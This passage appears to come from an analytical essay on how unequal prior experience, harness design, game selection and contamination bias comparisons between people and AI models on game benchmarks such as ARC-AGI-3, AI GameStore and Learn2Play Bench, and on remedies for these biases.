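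The rules also stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes five times as many actions scores only 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model that is stopped on the first level never reaches the later ones, which count far more toward the score, even if it would have played them well.

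People don't score 100% on this scale. From the published records of play, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but we would expect an average well below 100%, because 58% of attempts don't finish the game and the later levels count for most of the score. So a model that scored 50% would be doing about as well as the average tester, although it would seem to be only halfway to human level.

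### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the ARC Prize Foundation tested four models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by these two models and found that they often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should use them to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

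Both models also mistook the games for existing ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. This is *negative transfer*, and it happened even though the designers judged the games to be far from existing ones.

Winning a level sometimes hurt a model's later play. Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and ARC Prize found that the model kept acting on this theory and never recovered. An early win is therefore weak evidence that a player has understood a game, which supports giving later levels more weight.

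Scores then rose quickly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues trace the best official result from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% with the standard *harness* and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

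| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). By December the figure had become 81.2%, the highest score on the standard harness, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

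The competition on the fully private games ended in December. Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, which excluded the commercial models. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The best entry in a trial competition in 2025, also from Tufa Labs, had scored 12.58% on a much smaller hidden set.

Another leading entry shows how much these systems learn while they play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open Chinese model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can reread later.

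### What the harness changed

The large gap between the two columns of scores comes mainly from differences in what the model could remember. OpenAI looked into the standard harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 pictures at once, while people take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game.

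When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised earlier messages instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Neither change gives the model information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. People at the testing centre also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so in this respect the changes make the comparison with people fairer.

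Other harnesses include much more of their designers' thinking. Before the release, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The harness by Zeng and colleagues has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reached 99.95% with its own harness, and its agent wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. These designers could all study the public games, so their scores don't measure how well the harnesses would do on other kinds of games.

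Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, so the title goes too far in attributing Astra's score to the harness alone. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easy public games, far below Astra's score on the harder semi-private ones.

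Constantin notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Most of the adapter's benefit may therefore come from a better record of the game, or from what the model works out in its visible replies, rather than from preserving private reasoning.

### Better adaptation or closer experience

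The rise on the standard harness from under 1% to about 80% has two plausible explanations. Models may have become better at exploring, forming theories and giving up wrong ones, or their developers may have trained them on so many puzzle games that ARC-AGI-3 is no longer far from their experience. These explanations overlap, because practice on many different games could itself teach a model how to adapt, much as Harlow's monkeys acquired a learning set. The important question is how far the ability extends beyond games like those in training.

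The models very probably did not memorise solutions. The semi-private games could have leaked through AI companies' servers, but the competition used different games that those companies never received, and offline systems still scored above 70%. Memorisation is also a hard way to explain GPT-6 Astra's reliance on its record of the game. At the "high" level of reasoning effort, ARC Prize measured 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. If the model had memorised the solutions, losing the record of its discoveries would have lowered its score much less.

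Astra's notes are the most direct evidence of adaptation. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the length of each moving part. On 96% of levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level, which it can't have done by trying things at random.

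The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, also found the result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Nobody can tell how new these games were to a model without knowing what it trained on.

There has been plenty of material to train on. The public games have been available since March, the ARC Prize Foundation has released move-by-move records of all 342 human attempts at them, and people and programs have submitted nearly a million results. The foundation wants its official leaderboard to exclude systems specially prepared for the test. It can enforce this for harnesses, which it can inspect or replace, but not for training data. It also believes that models had already trained heavily on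 its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 had learned their colour code.

Two of Astra's results fit this explanation as well as they fit adaptation. Astra needs almost no deliberation to win, which could mean that it learns fast or that the games are familiar to it, since people tend to act without much thought when a task is familiar. It also beats successful players on 96% of levels, which may be because it explores better than they do or because it has met similar rules before and has less to find out.

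On balance, the evidence that models learn the rules of each game while playing is strong, but there is no comparable evidence that they would learn as well from games unlike any they trained on. The competition results suggest that preparing for this type of game helps considerably, because systems built for it made up for weaker models and limited hardware. For one entry, Frieder used reinforcement learning on recordings of the system's own play. Running that entry with and without this extra training, keeping everything else the same, would show how much the preparation helped.

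The Foundation knows which private games share rules with the public ones, so researchers could compare the leading models' scores on those games with their scores on equally hard private games that share no rules with the public ones. If experience explains the scores, a model should do clearly better on the games with shared rules. Equal scores would favour adaptation. Scores from the standard harness would be more useful than the adapter's, because a model that scores 100% on every game shows no difference between the two groups.

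The number of moves could also reveal knowledge that a player shouldn't have. The ARC Prize Foundation estimates the fewest moves that somebody who already understands each game would need to finish it. A first-time player normally needs more to find out the rules. Suppose the first level of a game depends on an arbitrary choice by its designer, such as which of four identical switches opens the way. A player has to try two or three on average, so a model that picks the right one first in game after game must have information from outside the game, whereas a model that makes the same wrong guesses as people and then corrects them quickly is learning.

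The clearest test would use games made after a model was trained. Faisal reports that the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas. Those tasks will be both harder and less familiar, so a low score could have either cause. The organisers could separate the two by making two more batches of ARC-AGI-3 games, one that recombines existing rules and one with rules from outside the set, and testing both on models and new human players. If people need 10% more moves with the unfamiliar rules and a model needs 200% more, the model's earlier success depended largely on experience. If the increase is about the same for both, the model can adapt to new rules about as well as people can.

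## How unequal experience biases comparisons of people and models

A difference in experience can account for the entire gap between two scores. Suppose a game has twelve rules, and a player who knows them all can win in ten moves. Two players each need five moves to discover a rule they don't know, so they learn equally fast. The first already knows nine of the rules from other games and wins in $10 + 3 \times 5 = 25$ moves. The second knows only four and wins in $10 + 8 \times 5 = 50$. If the first player is a person who sets the *human baseline* and the second is a model, the model is half as efficient as the person and would score 25% under the ARC-AGI-3 formula.

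Correcting for distance can reverse a ranking. Suppose the model needs only three moves to discover a rule. It then wins in $10 + 8 \times 3 = 34$ moves, still nine more than the person. But if the person had also started with four rules, they would have needed 50 moves, so the model learns faster despite its worse score.

This correction depends on an estimate of what each player knew. The scores of 25 and 34 would be the same if the model really knew eight of the rules, but it would then have spent 24 moves discovering the other four, or six moves each, and would be the slower learner after all.

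*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from cognitive science to such cases. *Performance* is what a learner does on a particular test, and *competence* is the underlying capacity, which the test conditions can hide. In the example, the number of moves is performance and the speed of discovering rules is competence. Unequal experience makes performance a poorer guide to competence, and whether it favors people or models depends on researchers' choice of games, players and conditions.

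### Games chosen because people can solve them

Keeping only the games that people can solve favours people. Suppose a designer has 100 candidate games, of which people can solve 70 and a model can also solve 70. Both can solve 49, only people can solve 21, only the model can solve 21, and neither can solve nine. If the designer keeps the games that people can solve, people score 100% and the model scores 49 out of 70, or 70%. If the designer also drops 28 of the games that the model can solve, to make the test harder for current models, the model's score falls to 21 out of 42, or 50%, although it could solve as many of the original games as people could.

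ARC-AGI-3 applies the first filter through its two-person rule. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) comes close to applying both filters. Its 70 games have hidden rules and appear as short strings of text. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, and the designers aimed for games at the limit of what models can do. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested on all 70, beat 50.

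Comparing 70 with 50 would match a group of people against a single model, because the 70 takes the best person for each game. Taking the best model for each game as well raises the models' total to 57. Battleday and colleagues use the human results only to confirm that people can beat the games. They recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some people played for more than an hour.

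*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Assuming that people score 100% is a simple example. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine common AI tests and found that they chose the official answer only 69.7% of the time. Many of the questions were about matters of judgement, such as irony or morality, so some of the official answers may be wrong. Either way, a model that chose the official answer 80% of the time would seem worse than people if they were assumed to score 100%, even though it chose that answer more often than they did.

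### Familiar genres and interfaces

Games in popular genres favour players who have encountered those genres before, and a short time limit increases the advantage. In the example above, with a limit of 30 moves, the first player would win and the second would fail, although they learn equally fast.

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on 100 games adapted from popular ones on the Apple App Store and the PC game store Steam. They started with 7,500 games and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. One language model then selected games that suited short sessions, and another wrote simplified versions. The researchers played these versions and had that second model fix the problems they found.

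The 106 human participants each played ten of the games for 120 seconds, and seven models had the same amount of game time. Because the models were too slow to play continuously, the *harness* paused the game every second, gave the model recent pictures, and collected its key presses for the next second. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

People who compared clips of the adapted games with clips of the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. Someone who had played the originals, or any of their imitators, therefore knew many of the rules before starting. The human median includes both these players and people who had never tried the genre. The models were probably trained on text about these genres, but that is different from practice at recognising a game's parts in a moving picture and pressing the right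 key.

The pauses could help either side. Models had no time limit on thinking, and many took at least 20 minutes over two minutes of play. But a model had to choose a whole second of key presses in advance, while a person could react partway through. To check whether slow reactions explained the models' low scores, Ying and colleagues looked at games that need little quick coordination. Models did about as badly on those, so reaction time was probably not the main cause.

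The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores in some games pull it down sharply. Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, multiplied the scores from all 100 games together, and took the hundredth root. Models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games. A model that scored 1 in 35 games and 27 in each of the other 65 would end up with about 8.5. The figure is therefore compatible with models scoring roughly a quarter of the human median in most games and failing completely in the rest.

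Scores have since risen a great deal. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that stores every picture from a game and lets the model look back at any of them or enlarge a part. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 120, 149 and 140 in three runs on the ten public AI GameStore games. The same model did far worse with a minimal harness, so at least part of its earlier difficulty came from how the harness presented and stored the game.

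A model can score above 100 overall without beating the median player in most games, because scores in individual games can reach 10,000. A model that scored 80 in nine games and 10,000 in the tenth would have a geometric mean of 130. Han and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the public games were in the model's training data.

Changing the form of a game can remove most of a model's disadvantage. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games in the text format of their own test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in about as many steps as people. The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. The change of format can't explain all of the improvement, because their harness also preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Turning a picture of 4,096 cells into a short string also requires deciding which objects matter, and players of the original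 have to work that out as part of the game.

### Unequal instruction and practice

Comparisons of people and language models favour whichever side gets more instruction and practice. In the phrase "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", so a reader has to keep track of one pair of words inside another. Early comparisons suggested that models handled such nesting less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training.

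Andrew Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less material than the people's training, and the models then did better than the people had. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that, before practising, people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences. Ying, Collins and colleagues cite this 2024 paper to show that researchers need to match the conditions for people and models. The models are long out of date, so the case matters only as history, but the ranking changed without any change in the models or the people.

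Instructions can also give people and models different aims. When Han and colleagues tested their harness on ARC-AGI-3, they instructed the model, Claude Opus 5.0, to finish each game in as few actions as possible. It used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. The people in that baseline were paid $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took. They had a reason to finish quickly, since they could then start another game, but no reason to spend time working out how to use fewer actions. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from knowing that the score would depend on the number of actions.

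Battleday and colleagues matched conditions more closely than most researchers do. People and models got the same information about levels, lives and remaining steps, and could look back at everything that had happened. Small differences remained, because the researchers encouraged people to take their time and make notes on paper, and promised models a bonus for each level.

They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when it received a short description of them with no advice on strategy. An experiment that explained the rules only to the people or only to the models could therefore produce almost any ranking.

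### Which people and which attempts

Choosing strong players raises the human score and choosing weak ones lowers it, so this bias can also favour either people or models. Some studies compare a model with a single person. *GameWorld* (2026), a test with 170 tasks in 34 browser games, includes results for two graduate students in computer science. One had never seen the games, and the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. Han and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 63% of the tasks with their harness, outperformed the novice. This compares the model with only one student, who may be much better or worse at browser games than most people.

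*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or contradict what players expect. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Both a student and a model that has learned from human writing would expect the opposite, so neither can rely on some of their *prior knowledge*, though the amount isn't necessarily the same for both.

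Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, with five or ten attempts each, depending on the game. Li and colleagues converted the scores to a scale on which 100 is the best possible score, or an estimate of it where they had no proof. The peak is a player's best score, and the gain compares the last few attempts with the first few. In the rows for models, OpenCode and Claude Code are the harnesses.

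| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All eligible students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (OpenCode) | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenCode) | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
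| GPT-5 Mini (OpenCode) | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the top human players outperform the best agent. This is true of peak scores, where the best students lead Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.2 points, but the model leads them by 7.5 points on the average over all attempts.

The peak comparison also depends on the researchers' choice to use the student with the highest peak for each game, so the first row can combine up to 20 different people. Even a group of modest players will usually include someone who does very well in a given game. If students' peaks were normally distributed with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of 25 students would score about 83. The model's figure involves no such selection because it averages the peaks of three runs. An equivalent figure would take the model's best peak from about 25 runs of each game.

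Selection may also explain some of the differences in behaviour. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents running Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues infer from this that people recover better from setbacks. But these were the three students with the highest peaks in each game, and anyone chosen for a high peak is likely to have set personal bests. The students' figure is also based on only 39 cases, 13 of which were personal bests, so the difference could be due to chance.

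Other conditions favoured the models. They could write and run programs, while students could use neither code nor AI tools. In *Model Auditor*, where the player has to work out how a hidden machine behaves and predict its outputs, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's settings and scored 100 on two attempts in one run. The two best students had almost stopped testing the machine by their last attempts.

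The results for all eligible students are the best guide to how an ordinary student does. These students' average peak of 43.6 is below that of every agent in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. The experiment is therefore evidence both that some student can outdo the model in a typical game and that the model outdoes most students.

### Training on relatives of the test

When developers train a model on tasks that resemble the test, the comparison favours the model. As with the generated ARC puzzles, this can happen even when the test itself isn't in the training data. *Game2Player* (2026) trained two small open models on gameplay and then tested them on GameWorld, which shares no games, tasks or success checks with the training collection. Both gained more than 20 points. Searching the training data for the test games would not have revealed that the trained models were much better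 prepared than the originals.

Battleday and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why recent models can discover the rules of many of their games. Developers now train models in a vast range of interactive environments, so a new short game may resemble several that the model has already practised. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often on the team's private games, which had never been on the internet, as on the public ones. This is good evidence that the model had not memorised solutions, but it doesn't show whether it had practised similar games.

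A person who has played hundreds of video games has also had this kind of practice, so it biases a comparison only to the extent that the model has had more of it than the people. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can tell how much more, but a model has learned the ARC colour code, which shows that training can make a type of test very familiar before the model takes it.

### The case for human games

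Ying, Truong and colleagues offer a good reply to complaints that game tests favour people. They argue that the games people make for one another are the right sample if the aim is human-like general intelligence. People design games as small-scale versions of real activities, from planning a campaign to reading another person's intentions, and keep the ones that others can learn and enjoy. A machine would need most of the abilities people use in daily life to play all such games well.

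No set of tasks is neutral, because every test gives more weight to some tasks than to others. A random sample of all the games a computer could run would consist mostly of games that nobody would build or want to play, and success at them would be weak evidence of whether a machine could cope in an office or a kitchen. A test with equal numbers of games that suit people and games that suit models would also be a choice of weights, and its purpose would be less obvious.

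On this view, prior knowledge is part of the ability that the test should measure. An employer who needs someone to run an unfamiliar booking system hires the applicant who learns it in an hour over the one who takes a day, even if the second would have been faster with the same background. Someone deciding whether a model can do a person's job should likewise use the score without correcting it for prior experience.

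I find no flaw in this as an argument about present competence, but it has to apply to both people and models. If a person's decades of experience count as ability, so does a model's training on thousands of games. A critic who accepts the human median without adjusting for experience can't dismiss GPT-5.6 Sol's score just because developers gave the model a lot of practice.

*Contamination* also remains a problem because it can make a model's test score overstate the competence that the test is meant to estimate. A test of 100 games is useful because it predicts how well a player will do on the many human games it leaves out. People's results probably generalise fairly well, since hardly anyone prepares for such a test. But a model trained on close relatives of the 100 games could do much better on them than on the rest.

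The argument gives less support to claims about learning. Ying, Truong and colleagues want to compare machines with people who have "the same level of experience, time, or other resources". Their experiment equalised playing time but not experience, so we can't tell from the 8.5% how much worse the models were at learning. We also can't tell whether a model plays as people do, because a machine could reach the human median in every game by methods no person would use. Ying, Collins and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's scores, from human-like performance, which also has similar errors and a similar spread of responses.

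### What each remedy controls

Researchers can control some of the effects of unequal experience on a comparison, though they can't give a person and a model the same experience.

Recording experience is the easiest step. Researchers can ask people how often they play games and which genres they know, and report separate baselines for frequent players and people who don't play. For models, the equivalent is a list of the interactive environments used in training, which only the developer can provide. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) treats strong performance within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and without such a list outsiders can't tell which of the two a model's score reflects. Reporting experience doesn't make people and models equally experienced, but it lets readers see which players a result applies to.

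Matching instruction and practice controls what happens during the experiment. Researchers could also give the rules to some players, both human and model, and withhold them from others. Suppose people and a model both need 50 moves without the rules, but with the rules people need 20 and the model needs 30. Discovering the rules then takes people 30 moves and the model 20, even though their totals without the rules are equal. Battleday and colleagues ran this comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for people. It separates discovering rules from using them, but a player can still discover rules quickly because they resemble familiar ones.

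Disguising a game for both people and models removes the help they get from familiar names and pictures, but leaves its structure as familiar as before. The same disguise can also hurt one group more than the other, as with the number version of tic-tac-toe. It can make a game harder to see, too, which may partly explain why people struggled with the masked platform game. When Han and colleagues displayed the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions without changing the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99 to 84 and it used more than twice as many actions. Researchers therefore need to test both people and models on the original and disguised versions, and compare how much each group's performance drops.

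Comparing learning curves focuses on how much players improve rather than how well they do. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) followed 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, over 709 games. Each person played at least 11 rounds of one of three games: Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, or CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Four agents that keep lessons from earlier games played 128 rounds of each game.

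All three games have an obvious move that is often bad. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as they can, which may leave them with few good moves later. Guo and colleagues used a program to evaluate every move. In positions where the obvious move was clearly worse than the best one, they counted how often players chose something better than the obvious move. The median person improved within the first ten games. On more specific measures, all 12 people who played Four in a Row chose the best column more often by the end, and 10 of the 11 Othello players made better decisions in critical positions. The agents sometimes improved but often lost their gains.

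These results suggest that people turn experience into lasting changes more reliably than those agents do, but two things complicate the comparison. Participants had to report no recent experience with their game, but some may have been recovering skills from childhood. The agents also sometimes misjudged where a piece would land in Four in a Row. An agent that can't work out the next position will struggle to apply a lesson it has learned, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that it learned nothing.

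The agents' designs may also have held them back. Li and colleagues tested two of the same designs, EvoTest and ReasoningBank, with Claude Opus 5 and found gains of 9.4 and 12.3 points. The same model gained 21.3 points in OpenCode, about as much as the best students. The results of Guo and colleagues therefore apply to particular ways of storing lessons, not to language models in general.

Like savings, learning curves understate the progress of a player whose high starting score leaves less room to improve. Someone who goes from 20 to 60 out of 100 gains 40 points, and someone who goes from 60 to 80 gains 20, but both close half the distance to a perfect score. Researchers should therefore report the starting score along with the gain. They should also change the details of the game between attempts, since a player can improve at a fixed game by remembering what worked. When Li and colleagues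 did this, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per attempt, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Much of Sonnet's improvement on the fixed game was apparently specific to that instance. Improvement on changing games still depends on experience, because earlier practice can teach a player how to learn, as it did Harlow's monkeys.

Reporting results by *transfer distance* addresses unequal experience most directly. Suppose people score 80 on games near their experience and 40 on games far from it, while a model scores 90 on games near its own experience and 50 on games far from it. The model is ten points better at either distance. But if 80 of the 100 games in a test are near for people and only 30 are near for the model, people average $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 40 = 72$ overall, ten points more than the model's $0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 50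 = 62$.

This remedy requires the two estimates described earlier for each game, and nobody has validated a way to make either. Rough categories would still help, such as whether a game belongs to a genre that the participants have played or resembles a known training environment. As with any measure of closeness, researchers would have to assign the categories before anyone plays. Otherwise, they could excuse all of the model's losses by saying the games were far from its experience.
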